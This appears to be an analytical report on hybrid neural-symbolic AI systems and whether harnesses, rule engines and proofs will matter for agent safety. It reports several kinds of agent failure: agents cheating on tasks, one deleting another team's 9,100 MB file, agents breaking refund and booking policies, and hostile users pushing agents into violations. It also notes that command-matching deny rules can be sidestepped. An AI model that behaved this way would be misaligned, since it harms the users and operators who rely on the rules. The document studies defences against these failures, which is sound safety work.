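# Will hybrid symbolic architectures matter for frontier AI safety by the 2030s?

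## Neural models, symbolic programs and why people combine them

A hybrid AI system, which many researchers call neurosymbolic, combines a neural network with a symbolic component. A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes from training on data. The symbolic component applies explicit, readable rules or logic and gives the same output for the same input. Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at any given date, are neural networks. Researchers disagree about whether safe systems in the 2030s will also need symbolic parts, or whether better networks will make such parts unnecessary. The disagreement is older than chatbots, but it matters more in practice now that companies let these models spend money and change files.

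### How a language model produces an answer

A neural network passes numbers through layers of simple connected units. Each connection has a weight, which sets its strength, and a large model has billions of weights. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, contrast this with ordinary software engineering, where people write the instructions by hand. A training algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the network makes mistakes, and the network develops features that no programmer chose.

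A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). *Neuro-Symbolic Software Verification* (2026) briefly describes the usual method, which is to train a transformer on web-scale text and code. In a transformer, each token can draw on every other token in the sequence. A second stage of training then rewards outputs that people prefer, or that pass a check in mathematics or programming. Developers reward examples of good conduct and hope that the tendency carries over to new cases. They don't write rules about matters such as rudeness or refunds into the weights at either stage. *Agent Harness Design* (2026), a guide from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, cites the company's co-founder Chris Olah for the view that such systems are "grown more than they are built".

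To answer a question, the model reads the prompt and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Software picks one token, usually by weighted chance, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole response is therefore a product, which Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *BEAVER*, write in a form equivalent to this:

P(response | prompt) = P(t₁ | prompt) × P(t₂ | prompt, t₁) × … × P(tₙ | prompt, t₁ … tₙ₋₁)

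Here t₁ to tₙ are the tokens of the response. Bad responses also have a probability under this formula, often a tiny one. Training can lower that probability without making it zero, so good behaviour is a matter of how often the model responds well. Developers can remove the randomness by always choosing the most likely token, which makes the answer repeatable, but it may still be wrong, and a small change in the prompt can change it.

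Safety testers therefore report rates. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of tests on leading models, gives the share of runs in which a model cheated on an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that rates ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one run, a model that was supposed to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using. A rate of 0.8% is very good by the standard of the field, but it was measured only on those 25 scenarios, and users have to guess how well it applies to others.

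### A refund limit, written twice

Suppose a shop puts a language model in charge of complaints, and the owner wants no refund above $200 without a manager's approval. The owner can write this in the prompt: "Do not refund more than $200 unless a manager has approved it." The sentence then joins the rest of the text that the model reads, and it shifts the probabilities of what comes next, probably by a lot. Or a programmer can put the limit into the software that pays out the money:

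```
if amount > 200 and not manager_approved:
    refuse
```

The result of these two lines depends only on the amount and the approval, not on how long the conversation has run or how persuasive the customer is. A reader can therefore work out in a minute what will happen in every possible case.

*Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) offers one measurement of how reliably models follow rules in a prompt. In 300 risky cases that human reviewers checked, models broke the organisation's rules in 286 (95.3%) when the prompt left them out and in 122 (40.7%) when it included them. The improvement varied widely by model. With the rules in the prompt, GPT-5.4 nano still broke them in 51 of its 60 cases, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 15 of 60. The 40.7% probably overstates the failure rate for a plain numerical limit, because the experimenters withheld facts about particular people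 and files that a model, or two lines of code, would need to apply the rules.

*Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment closer to the shop example. The researchers gave 13 small open models queues of ten requests. In one set of tasks, the requests were for refunds, and a refund over the limit was forbidden unless a manager had approved it. The seventh request in each queue was forbidden. The third was either an ordinary request or a look-alike, which had the same kind of restriction, but someone with authority had lifted it, so granting the request was correct. All 13 models granted the forbidden request more often after a look-alike than after an ordinary request. Across all the tasks, the worst affected model, Nemotron-3.5-Lightning, went from 84 violations in 1,536 runs to 813, while the least affected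 went from none to 4. The effect persisted in the models that the researchers retested with randomness turned off.

These models were small enough to run on a single graphics chip, and the task prompt left them to infer the rule, so the results are weak evidence about a frontier model given a clear instruction. Repetition raises the risk for any model, though. If each request carries a 5% chance of a breach, the chance of at least one breach in N independent requests is 1 − 0.95^N, which passes one half at N = 14. At 0.8% it takes 87 requests, which a large retailer could receive even in a slow morning. Tian and colleagues point out that this calculation overstates the danger when some requests are riskier than others, so they measured the effect directly by sending the same request ten times, each time in a fresh session with a look-alike earlier in the queue. The worst affected model committed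 a breach at least once in about three of every four cases.

The coded limit also has gaps. It doesn't stop the model from issuing two refunds of $150 each, or store credit through another route. If the model fills in `manager_approved`, the limit again depends on the model. No short rule can determine whether a customer's story about a broken kettle justifies a refund, which is why the shop wanted a language model. Combining the two is therefore appealing, because the network can handle the conversation while a few lines of code enforce the limit.

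### Agents, tool calls and harnesses

A language model by itself only produces text, so it needs other software to issue a refund. The vocabulary for that software has settled only recently. A tool is an action the software offers the model, such as reading a file, searching the web or paying a customer. A tool call is structured text in which the model names a tool and fills in the details, for instance `issue_refund` with an order number and the amount 180. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* says that the model can express the intent to call a tool, but something else has to execute the call.

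That something else is the harness, which is everything in an agent except the model. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* describes agents as typically just models "using tools based on environmental feedback in a loop", and names customer support, including refunds, as one of two especially promising uses. In the shop, a turn of the loop begins when the harness sends the model the conversation and a list of tools. The model writes a tool call. The harness checks the call against whatever rules it has, and either runs it or refuses. It then adds the result to the conversation and sends everything back to the model, which writes another call or a reply to the customer.

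*Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) notes that the term "agent harness" still has no single definition. In *What makes a harness a harness*, Macedo (2026) proposes four necessary parts: the loop, an interface to tools, some management of what the model reads, and at least one control that does not depend on the model's obedience. This test is stricter than common usage because it excludes systems that rely wholly on a well-worded prompt. Symbolic components usually come in at the fourth part, and Macedo calls politely instructing the model the weakest of controls.

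Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, is a commercial product with the same division. According to Anthropic's documentation, permission rules are "enforced by Claude Code, not by the model". Instructions in the prompt affect what the model tries to do but don't change what the harness allows. The documentation also covers the equivalent of the two $150 refunds. A rule that refuses commands beginning with `git push`, which publishes code to a shared server, does not catch the same action written as `git -C . push`, because the rule matches the text of a command and the same action can be written in many ways.

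### How the dispute arose

Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* describes symbolic AI as an early front-runner that represented knowledge as formal rules and logical relations between concepts. For decades, its researchers expected such rules to be enough on their own. Their most ambitious project, Cyc, began in 1984 under the computer scientist Doug Lenat. His team wrote down common sense one statement at a time, such as that people love their children and that seeing someone you love makes you smile. From these, an inference program could conclude that seeing your child would make you smile. Cyc now holds more than 25 million such statements. Like symbolic AI generally, Cyc was brittle. Every rule of this kind has exceptions, since some people do not love their children, and a program that reasons flawlessly from a false rule can reach a false conclusion.

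In the early 2010s neural networks pulled far ahead of symbolic programs. They could handle messy images and language because nobody had to write the exceptions down. In 2019 the computer scientist Richard Sutton argued that methods which exploit more computing power always end up beating hand-built knowledge. Bengio and colleagues attribute most of the past decade's advances to larger training runs, and the more recent ones increasingly to models that work for longer and write out intermediate steps. In 2025 systems of this newer sort from Google and OpenAI solved International Mathematical Olympiad problems at gold-medal level, even though logical reasoning was supposed to be the weak point of neural networks.

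Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has been the best-known advocate of combining the two approaches. In 2023 he and Lenat published a test in which GPT-3, an early language model, had to translate an English question into Cyc's logical language. The output looked right but was full of errors, including a statement that a date was touching a blue object. GPT-3 is long obsolete, but researchers still argue for hybrids. Belle and Marcus (2026), in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, reject the idea that scaling is enough and recommend hybrids especially where explanation and trust matter. d'Avila Garcez (2025), in *Neurosymbolic AI*, argues that a network's small errors build up over a long chain of reasoning, whereas a logical rule applies exactly at every step. He concedes that the leading companies have not adopted the approach as mainstream.

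In 2025, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence asked its members whether neural networks alone would reach human-level intelligence, and the vast majority said no, according to Scientific American. But Yann LeCun, one of the founders of modern deep learning, has called neurosymbolic methods "incompatible" with the way networks learn. Some celebrated AI successes have been hybrids. Stockfish, the best chess program, combines a neural network with a symbolic tree of allowable moves, and people now disagree about whether coding agents such as Claude Code are hybrids too.

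Most of this dispute has been about whether networks can reason well enough without symbolic help. The capability half of Marcus's case has weakened as models have improved. As of December 2026, leading models carry out long technical tasks with little direction. The UK government's AI Security Institute built a simulated company network called Zero Energy, with no deliberately planted way in, as its hardest test of hacking skill. The institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) covers the two OpenAI models that solved it with their cyber safeguards switched off.

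### Real permissions, and no proof

Safety remains a concern despite that progress, because people usually give more capable agents more to do. Anthropic's glossary for Claude Code describes agents that edit files, run commands, start other agents and keep working in the cloud after the user has closed the laptop. An agent with a company's passwords can delete the only copy of some data, which is a more serious error than one in a chat window that wastes a reader's time.

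In principle, one could try to prove that a neural network will behave as intended. A network, as *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) notes, follows a precise sequence of instructions like any other program, and mathematicians have methods for proving things about programs. The difficulty is the number of possible inputs. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) considers a property that must hold on every input up to n tokens long. The number of inputs grows as the size of the vocabulary to the power n, and a verifier that can only query the model from outside must, in the worst case, try them all. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and prompts of twenty tokens, there are 10^100 inputs, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A proof is practical only if the inputs have a compact description that lets a verifier handle huge families of them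 at once, and no one has found such a description for ordinary conversation.

Researchers can do something narrower. Wadhwa and colleagues take a single prompt and explore the tree of possible responses, always extending the likeliest unfinished one and running a fixed check on each completed one. If responses that make up 90% of the probability have passed, 4% have failed and 6% remain unfinished, then the true chance of an acceptable response is certain to lie between 90% and 96%. They applied the method to five open models with 4 to 70 billion weights, looking for leaked private data, insecure code and toxic language. To draw conclusions about more than one prompt, they had to sample prompts, and those conclusions hold with 95% confidence. An agent handles a long series of prompts, many of them containing text that strangers wrote, and no existing method bounds what a frontier model will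 do across all of them.

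## What counts as a hybrid system, and what counts as mattering for safety

People who argue about whether Claude Code is a hybrid mostly agree about what it contains but disagree about what "hybrid" means. Definitions range from ones that cover every AI product on sale to ones that no existing system meets, so a forecast about hybrid systems means little until someone defines the term. "Mattering for safety" is just as vague, because a system can contain a symbolic component that never prevents an accident.

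### Four places for a symbolic component

A symbolic component can sit in four places, and the place largely decides whether the model can get round it.

One place for rules is inside the network's architecture, where engineers can build some of them into the arithmetic so that no setting of the weights will break them. Chiatti, Cochez and colleagues (2026), in *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI*, give the example of networks whose output rotates with the input. They also describe a layer that gives forbidden outputs a probability of zero. In a language model, this means ruling out, at each step, every token that would break a required format. The shop's `issue_refund` call is then always well formed, but it can still request a refund of $18,000.

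Developers can also use a symbolic program during training and then leave it out of the finished system. Lean, a proof checker, accepts a mathematical proof only if every step follows. Developers can reward a model each time Lean accepts one of its proofs, which makes the model better at proving theorems. Unless they also ship Lean, the customer receives only a network. Another method is to write a rule into the loss function, the measure of error that training reduces. Logic Tensor Networks do this by giving a statement a truth value between 0 and 1, which training pushes upwards. Belle and Marcus, who favour hybrids, concede that a network may not obey such a rule after training.

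*Position* (Kong, Zhang and Liu, 2026) collects some results from Sudoku. SATNet, a 2019 network that learns from a softened version of logical constraints, solved 98.3% of puzzles like those in its training set, which started with 31 to 42 digits filled in. It solved 3.2% of puzzles that started with 17 to 34 digits. SATNet is tiny beside a frontier model, and its results are little evidence of how well one would do at Sudoku, but they show that a network trained with guidance from rules can fail badly when the cases change.

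A tool sits outside the network, and the model decides when to call it. Belle and Marcus describe an early ChatGPT extension that turned a question about the distance from Chicago to Tokyo into a lookup in Wolfram Alpha, a calculating engine. The lookup is dependable, but the model may answer without calling the tool, translate the question badly, or ignore a correct result. Kong and colleagues take these three failures from research published in 2024. Current models probably make them less often, but nothing in this design prevents them.

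The last place is around the model, where a component checks every output or action before it takes effect. Kong and colleagues write this as a formula, which amounts to:

output = f(x) if f(x) passes the check, and g(x) otherwise

Here x is the problem, f is the neural network and g is a symbolic solver. AKOrN, the leading purely neural solver in the comparison, gets 89.5% of the harder puzzles right. With the check in place, the other 10.5% go to the symbolic solver, so every grid that reaches the user obeys the rules of Sudoku, however bad the network is. But the check doesn't catch errors in reading the puzzle. In NeurASP, where a network reads images of digits and a symbolic solver fills in the grid, the solver can correctly solve the wrong puzzle if the network misreads a digit.

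Sudoku suits this design unusually well because its rules can be stated in a sentence and a solver can take over when the model's answer fails the check. If a shop's model fails a check while handling a complaint about a broken kettle, no program can settle the complaint in its place, so the harness can only refuse the refund or refer the case to a manager.

### Kautz's six types

The computer scientist Henry Kautz introduced a much-cited classification of hybrid systems at a conference in 2020, before today's agents existed. *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes its six types as a scale of rising maturity. The types correspond only roughly to the four places.

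| Kautz's type | How the parts combine | Example | Nearest place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | An ordinary network takes in symbols and puts out symbols | A language model | None |
| 2 | A symbolic solver calls a network for guidance | AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go | Around the model |
| 3 | A network and a symbolic program work side by side | A system that answers questions about pictures | Tool, or around the model |
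| 4 | Symbolic rules determine how a network trains | A network that learns from problems a symbolic program generated | Training |
| 5 | Rules enter the loss function and the weights | Logic Tensor Networks | Training and architecture |
| 6 | Full symbolic reasoning takes place inside the network | None, according to Kautz | Architecture |

d'Avila Garcez notes that some people find Type 1 a stretch, since it is standard deep learning. *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration* adds that several rival taxonomies have appeared since and that none has won general acceptance.

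The scale measures how closely the neural and symbolic parts merge. A safety engineer has some reason to prefer a loose connection, because an auditor can read a check placed around the model without understanding the network. The scale leaves out whether the model can skip the symbolic part, which probably matters more for safety than how tightly the two are coupled. Kautz's own work now concentrates on tools. The University of Virginia's *Neurosymbolic Reasoning* describes it as enabling language models to use formal reasoning tools, and lists his 2025 article *Tools Are All You Need*.

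### Hard cases

The definition of a symbolic component requires both readable rules and repeatable output. A language model that always picks the most likely token gives repeatable answers, but nobody can read the rule behind them. An English instruction doesn't qualify either, because a neural network determines how it is applied in each case, even though the instruction itself is readable.

A Python interpreter, which runs Python code, passes on both counts. But the model writes the code and usually decides whether to run it, and the interpreter will run harmful code, such as a program that wipes a disk, as exactly as harmless code. Belle and Marcus ask in a footnote, without settling the question, whether an interpreter counts in the same way as a SAT solver, a program that checks whether a set of logical conditions can all be true together. The two do seem to differ, because a correct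 SAT solver gives the right answer for whatever formula it receives, whereas an interpreter guarantees only that the code ran as written. Chiatti and colleagues count any computer program.

A unit test is a short program that runs a piece of code on chosen inputs and checks the results against the expected ones. It is symbolic too, and its value for safety depends on who controls it. An agent may write its own tests and stop when they pass, or a company may set its servers to reject any code that fails tests written by somebody else, which the model can't skip. Kong and colleagues blur this distinction by citing Reflexion as part of their evidence for mandatory checking. Reflexion is a method that raised the score of GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, from 80% to 91% on a programming benchmark, but the model wrote those tests itself, and 9% of its programs still failed the benchmark.

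Now suppose the shop has a second language model read its rulebook and approve or reject each refund. The harness can send every refund to this judge, so the first model cannot bypass it. But a neural network applies the rules, so two differently worded requests for the same refund may get different verdicts. The judge is therefore a neural component, even though its rulebook is readable. Kong and colleagues classify it the same way, because a learned judge sometimes accepts what it should reject. It may still be good protection, since a judge that catches 99% of improper refunds could prevent more harm than a coded limit that covers 5% of them.

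AI developers use the word "constitution" for a plain-English document that describes how a model should behave. They train the model to follow it and may also put parts of it in the prompt. No program executes its clauses, so it isn't symbolic in the relevant sense, even if it is worded like a legal document.

An operating-system sandbox sets explicit rules about what a program may do, such as which folders it may write to and which network addresses it may contact. The operating system applies these rules to every attempt, so a model running in a sandbox counts as a hybrid system, even though the rules cover only files and addresses, not tasks such as refunds. People who reserve "neurosymbolic" for systems that reason in logic would exclude it. This report includes it because advocates of symbolic safety want written rules that hold regardless of the network's output.

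### The argument over Claude Code

These rulings make Claude Code a hybrid. In April 2026, after some of its source code leaked, Gary Marcus's *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM* described it in those words and credited its symbolic parts. Marcus reported that at its centre is a 3,167-line kernel called print.ts. Much of the kernel, he said, is one large if-then conditional, with 486 branch points and 12 levels of nesting, inside a deterministic loop that the founders of symbolic AI would have recognised. He said Anthropic wrote it this way because a language model is too erratic to trust with patterns that must be right. He also counted Code Interpreter, which ChatGPT uses to run Python, as a hybrid, because calling code hands part of the work to symbolic AI.

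Nearly all software consists of loops and conditionals. If these are enough to make a system neurosymbolic, then so is the code that checks a chatbot user's password, and no company has ever sold a purely neural product. One reader commented under Marcus's essay that OpenAI had screened GPT-3's output with simple string matching years earlier. Some researchers in the field accept this consequence. Chiatti and colleagues call ordinary industrial software "implicitly neurosymbolic" when hand-written code surrounds a neural network. They add that industry developed this pattern largely without the academic field. That makes it odd to treat the pattern as a vindication of the field.

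Marcus accepts a broad definition of neurosymbolic AI. He told Nature, in an article that Scientific American reprinted, that it is "a very large universe", and he said at the World Science Festival that what people call the harness is really symbolic AI. He answers critics mainly by citing the history of the debate. In a post that May, Marcus (2026) wrote that he had argued for 30 years that symbolic tools must be part of the solution, that others had denied it for a decade, and that the labs' use of harnesses was "absolute vindication". In a footnote to his Claude Code essay, he calls the symbolic part "a mess", and in the essay he treats the combination of neural and symbolic methods as only the start of a longer programme built on knowledge, reasoning and world models.

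As a historical point, this has some force against anyone who said that networks would need no help. Marcus's causal claim, that Claude Code is better because it is neurosymbolic and not because of scaling, is much weaker. The leaked file shows only that the conditionals exist. To show that they explain the improvement, someone would have to compare the same model in a simpler harness and an older model in Claude Code's harness. Marcus reports neither experiment. Counting branch points also doesn't distinguish a branch that blocks a dangerous command from one that tidies up text on the screen.

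Leslie Kaelbling, a roboticist at MIT, considers the argument over which side is right a distraction. "I'm a magpie," she told Nature for the same article. "I'll do anything that makes my robots better." That is a reasonable approach to building robots, but a forecaster needs to define a hybrid system, because two honest people could score the same product in 2030 in opposite ways. They are more likely to agree if they ask what the symbolic parts do.

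### Three claims about safety

Even Belle and Marcus don't say that hybrid systems are safe. They call the approach likely necessary for progress but insufficient on its own, and warn that formal methods may miss harms that nobody can quantify. So it helps to separate three claims, using the shop's $200 refund limit as an example.

The **presence claim** is that leading AI systems will contain symbolic components. The shop's system contains such a component once a programmer adds the two lines to the payment software.

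The **contribution claim** is that removing those components would measurably raise the rate of serious harm. If the model would never try to pay out more than $200 without approval, the two lines are present but do not reduce harm.

The **reliance claim** is that the main argument for the safety of a leading system will rest on a symbolic guarantee. A guarantee is a proof that, if stated assumptions hold, a class of behaviour cannot occur or that its probability is bounded. Suppose an insurer asks the shop's owner why the system is safe. If the owner shows that the code makes an unapproved refund above $200 impossible, as long as the approval field is accurate, the answer relies on a guarantee. If the owner says the model made no mistakes in 10,000 trial conversations, the answer relies on a track record. Reliance does not imply contribution, because an owner could rely on the code even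 if the model would have behaved perfectly without it.

### How to score the claims in 2030 and 2035

Kong and colleagues set a good example by stating in advance what would refute their thesis. It fails if a purely neural system breaks the rules in fewer than 1% of cases on a preregistered test with unfamiliar kinds of problem. Much depends on that threshold, since a network that still got nine puzzles in every thousand wrong would refute the thesis.

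Scorers first need a list of leading systems. They could reasonably choose the five developers whose models rank highest on an independent index that combines many benchmarks, then list the most capable general-purpose agent each one sells at the end of 2030. They would make a new list at the end of 2035. The list has to contain agents because most symbolic components are in the harness, which a bare model lacks. It omits unreleased systems, which outsiders cannot inspect, and products for a single industry, such as software that sets drug doses.

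The presence claim is true if at least four of the five agents, in their default settings, have a component that applies written rules to what the model tries to do. The component must run on every action the rules cover, and the model must be unable to switch it off. Permission rules, sandboxes and mandatory verifiers all qualify. A password check does not, because it acts on the user, and neither does a Python tool that the model can ignore. Documentation or source code should settle most cases. Where they don't, a tester can have the model attempt a forbidden action and see whether anything stops it. Claude Code would pass already, because its harness enforces permission rules whatever the model produces. It would therefore be unsurprising if the claim were true in 2030. If it were false, that would mean developers had come to trust their models enough to drop such limits.

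The contribution claim needs an experiment. Upreti, Sypherd and Belle (2026) propose a roughly suitable one in *Agentic Cognitive Depth*, though for a different purpose. They distinguish having a component from using it well, and suggest removing tools from an agent to compare its performance with the full set against its performance with each tool alone. They leave running the experiment to future work. A safety version would give the same model the same tasks with and without its symbolic components, in a simulated company where its actions have no real effects. Testers would count the runs in which the agent destroyed data beyond recovery, moved money without authority, leaked confidential records or opened a system to attackers. Some tasks should include customer messages or web pages written to manipulate the agent.

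When testers remove a rule from the software, they should leave it in the prompt. Otherwise they would partly measure the effect of telling the model the rule, which was large in the experiments on policy violations described earlier. Testers also have to remove components together as well as singly, because two components may block the same action. If a permission rule and a sandbox both stop an agent from deleting a folder, removing only one changes nothing.

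The contribution claim is true if, in at least three of the five agents, removing all the symbolic components at least doubles the rate of serious harm and the 95% confidence interval rules out no change. Better models make this harder to measure because they cause serious harm less often. With the usual statistical settings (a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference), telling a rate of 1% from one of 2% takes about 2,300 runs with the components and another 2,300 without them. Telling 0.1% from 0.2% takes about 23,500 of each. Automated testing can handle that many runs, but someone has to pay for it and publish the results. If published comparisons cover fewer than three of the agents, the claim is unresolved rather than false.

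The reliance claim is true if, for at least one of the five agents, the developer's main published case for safety contains a formal statement of something the agent cannot do, the assumptions behind it, and a proof that a verifier has accepted. The excluded behaviour must be one of the serious harms that the developer names as a chief risk. The conclusion must also depend on the proof, so that it no longer follows if the proof is removed. An ordinary sandbox that has survived many attempts to break it does not qualify, because it offers only a track record. A proof that the sandbox lets no data out could qualify if the developer gave it as the main reason for release. If a developer publishes no such argument, its agent does not qualify, because the claim concerns the arguments developers actually make.

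This is by far the most demanding of the three tests. Kong and colleagues limit their case for symbolic checking to problems where people can state the constraints, checking is easy compared with solving, and violations have serious consequences. Violations by general-purpose agents often do have serious consequences. The condition about stating the constraints is harder to meet, because nobody has yet defined "serious harm" for such an agent in a form that a program could check.

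## Rule engines that limit what an agent may do

Harm is easier to define for an agent with a narrow job. An airline's support agent may cancel a ticket only for the customer who owns it, and only before the flight departs. A rule engine is a program that allows, blocks or changes a proposed action according to written rules like these. It gives more protection when more of the rules that matter are as clear as the airline's, and when the agent can't cause harm in ways the rules don't cover.

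### One cancellation, step by step

Suppose a customer called Dana has logged in and asks the airline's agent to cancel her trip to Lisbon. The model proposes a call to a tool named `cancel_ticket` and fills in a ticket number. The harness hands the call to the rule engine, which looks up the facts independently of the model. It reads the ticket's owner and departure time from the airline's database, Dana's identity from the login session and the time from the server's clock. Then it runs a few lines like these:

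```
ticket = database.find(ticket_id)
if ticket.owner != session.customer:
    deny("This ticket belongs to another customer.")
if ticket.departure <= clock.now():
    deny("This flight has already departed.")
allow
```

If the call passes both tests, the harness carries out the cancellation. Otherwise it leaves the database unchanged and returns the reason to the model as the result of the call. The model can then correct a wrong ticket number and try again or, if the flight left yesterday, tell Dana so.

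τ²-Bench, a widely used test of customer-service agents, gives its airline agent the rule about past flights only in the prompt. Hong, She and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, observed that the agent can therefore cancel a flight that has already taken place. Their own ownership check has a subtler weakness. The model supplies the customer's ID as an extra argument, and the engine compares it with the owner in the database. This catches a model that picks the wrong ticket, but not one that a caller has talked into entering the owner's ID, unless another rule ties the ID to a successful login.

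*LeanGuard* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) describes a rule engine that is stricter about which facts it accepts. It ignores any statement in a message or file that the customer has approved something. It accepts only a confirmation tied to the exact action, and each confirmation works once. The engine also records every approved call before the tool runs. If the connection fails and the agent tries again, the engine can block the second attempt because the record shows that the first may have gone through. A programmer could also use such a record to write a rule limiting the total refunded, which would close the gap that let two payments of $150 through the shop's refund limit.

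### Six kinds of check

Hong and colleagues sort the available checks into six kinds and illustrate each with an airline agent. An application programming interface (API) is the set of calls one program can make to another.

| Check | What it does | Airline example |
|---|---|---|
| API validation | Compares a tool call with stored data before the tool runs | Confirm that the customer owns the ticket |
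| Schema constraint | Rejects output in the wrong format | Accept only a well-formed call to an airline tool or a message to the customer |
| Temporal logic | Restricts the order of actions | Block all other tools until the customer has logged in |
| Information flow | Tracks where data came from and where it may go | Keep other passengers' details away from the agent |
| User confirmation | Has the software, rather than the model, ask the user | Require a confirmation before each cancellation |
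| Response template | Has a program write the message | Show a fixed summary after a cancellation |

Both tests in Dana's case are API validation, which is ordinary programming. Temporal logic is a notation for statements about the sequence of events. LeanGuard's version can express that a condition was true at the previous event, was true at least once before, or has stayed true since some earlier event. A programmer can use these terms to require the agent to read an order before changing it, or to forbid it from exchanging the same order twice.

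User confirmation and response templates each remove a step from the model's control. A model that has to ask "Shall I cancel?" can fail to ask or misread the answer. If it also writes the summary, it can state the wrong refund amount.

### Which rules a program can enforce

Hong and colleagues first reviewed 80 benchmarks that test the safety or security of tool-using agents. In 49 of them, the agent received no safety rules and had to rely on common sense. Another 19 gave only broad goals, such as refusing anything "unsafe", without defining the word. Five gave too little information to classify. The remaining seven had rules definite enough to check against a record of the agent's actions, but two of those had separate rules for each task, so only five had a checkable set of rules that covered all of an agent's work.

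All five were for agents with a narrow job, four of them in customer service. None of the 55 benchmarks for general-purpose agents had such a set. An airline agent has a short list of tools, each with a known purpose, so its designers can ask what might go wrong with each. Nobody can do that for an agent that might edit a film or reconfigure a server. A user could write new rules for every task, but few would, and if a model writes them, the rules are only as reliable as the model.

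Benchmark designers also disagree about what common sense requires. In one benchmark, an agent must ask permission whenever it shares private information, while in another it must judge whether the social setting makes sharing suitable. Even a single benchmark can be inconsistent. In CRMArena-Pro, which tests agents that handle customer records, the agent must refuse, on privacy grounds, to say whether a sales lead is qualified "considering recent discussions", but must answer almost the same question when it begins "after assessing recent discussions", so no rule could satisfy both requirements.

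The researchers looked more closely at the rules of τ²-Bench and of CAR-bench, which tests in-car voice assistants. To add a high-stakes case, they had language models generate rules for MedAgentBench, a test of assistants that handle medical records. They set aside sentences that only gave information or that the agent's behaviour could not satisfy, which left 126 requirements. They judged that a program could enforce 93 of these (74%), made up of 42 of 51 for τ²-Bench, 17 of 18 for CAR-bench and 34 of 57 for the medical rules. The share was 86% for the two sets that people wrote and 60% for the set that models wrote. Medicine may be harder to reduce to rules, or the models may have written vaguer ones.

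API validation alone was enough for 61 of the 93 requirements. Adding schema constraints, confirmations and templates brought the total to 88, or 95%. Only the other five, all medical, needed temporal logic or information-flow tracking, the more demanding methods on which much recent research has concentrated. These percentages count every requirement equally, whether it concerns a car's fog lights or a drug dose, so they don't measure what share of the possible harm a program could prevent.

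The requirements that were hard to enforce fell into four groups. Some concerned tone, such as a medical assistant staying neutral. Others forbade the agent to make things up, which a program can't check because it has no list of every true statement. A third group prescribed a procedure, such as asking for the customer's details before the details of the trip. The last group looked like definite rules but needed common sense to apply. In τ²-Bench, for example, the agent must not offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it, which requires a judgment about what counts as asking.

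Designers can sometimes rewrite such a requirement. For example, they could enforce the booking procedure by giving each of its two stages to a separate agent. Hong and colleagues also suggest blocking compensation until the customer's reply is exactly the word "compensation", but a customer who writes "I want my money back" would then get nothing. For rules that can't be rewritten acceptably, the researchers recommend using a model as a judge and accept that it will sometimes be wrong.

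### Violations and completed tasks

Critics expect such checks to hinder the agent. Hong and colleagues tested this by running OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5 with and without the checks, keeping the full rules in the prompt both times. In the runs without checks, the same checking code recorded violations but did not block them.

| Test | Model | Runs with a violation, without checks | With checks | Tasks completed, without checks | With checks |
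|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench, airline | GPT-4o | 52% | 0% | 36% | 48% |
| τ²-Bench, airline | GPT-5 | 20% | 0% | 68% | 70% |
| CAR-bench | GPT-5 | 21% | 0% | 59% | 72% |
| MedAgentBench, two general tools | GPT-5 | 39% | – | 64% | – |
| MedAgentBench, eight specific tools | GPT-5 | 23% | 0% | 59% | 67% |
| MedAgentBench, hostile user, two general tools | GPT-5 | 78% | – | – | – |
| MedAgentBench, hostile user, eight specific tools | GPT-5 | 62% | 0% | – | – |

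The same code counts violations and blocks them, so a count of zero shows only that the programmers installed it properly. The count also covers only the rules they coded. For the medical assistant, they added 23 of the 34 enforceable requirements. Of the rest, one was already in the benchmark and ten needed a doctor's knowledge, such as the right dosage units for each drug.

The completion rates are more informative. They rose in every comparison, although the changes on τ²-Bench could be due to chance, and GPT-5's gain there was one task out of 50. The gain on CAR-bench was too large to attribute to chance, as was the medical gain over the same eight tools without checks. After reading the transcripts, the researchers attribute the gains to refusals that include a reason, which stop the model from finishing with a wrong action and indicate what to try instead. The medical results also suggest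 a simpler measure. Replacing two tools that could send any request to the records system with eight specific ones cut violations from 39% to 23%, even without rule enforcement.

Violations on τ²-Bench also fell with a better model, from 52% with GPT-4o to 20% with GPT-5, although the researchers couldn't classify another 10% of GPT-5's runs. Neither is a leading model any longer. *Unfinished-Bench* (2026) covers 12 models, including more recent ones such as GLM 5.3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. On average, they broke 4.7% of rules that the user stated and 32.2% of rules that appeared only in documents. Six models broke between half and two-thirds of the rules in documents, while the other six broke between 0.5% and 6.2%. When the experimenters made the agents more persistent, the averages rose to 8.5% and 43.6%, but GLM 5.3 still broke only 1.0% of the rules in documents. The best models therefore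 leave a rule engine far fewer violations to prevent than Hong and colleagues' figures suggest, at least when no one is attacking the agent.

### What a proof about a rule engine covers

Ordinary code can contain bugs, including the code of a rule engine. Sankar and colleagues wrote LeanGuard in Lean, the proof checker, so that they could prove things about the engine itself. They first defined mathematically what each rule means for any history of events. LeanGuard then decides on a call as follows:

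allow = (some permit holds) and (every requirement holds) and (no prohibition applies) and (no error occurred)

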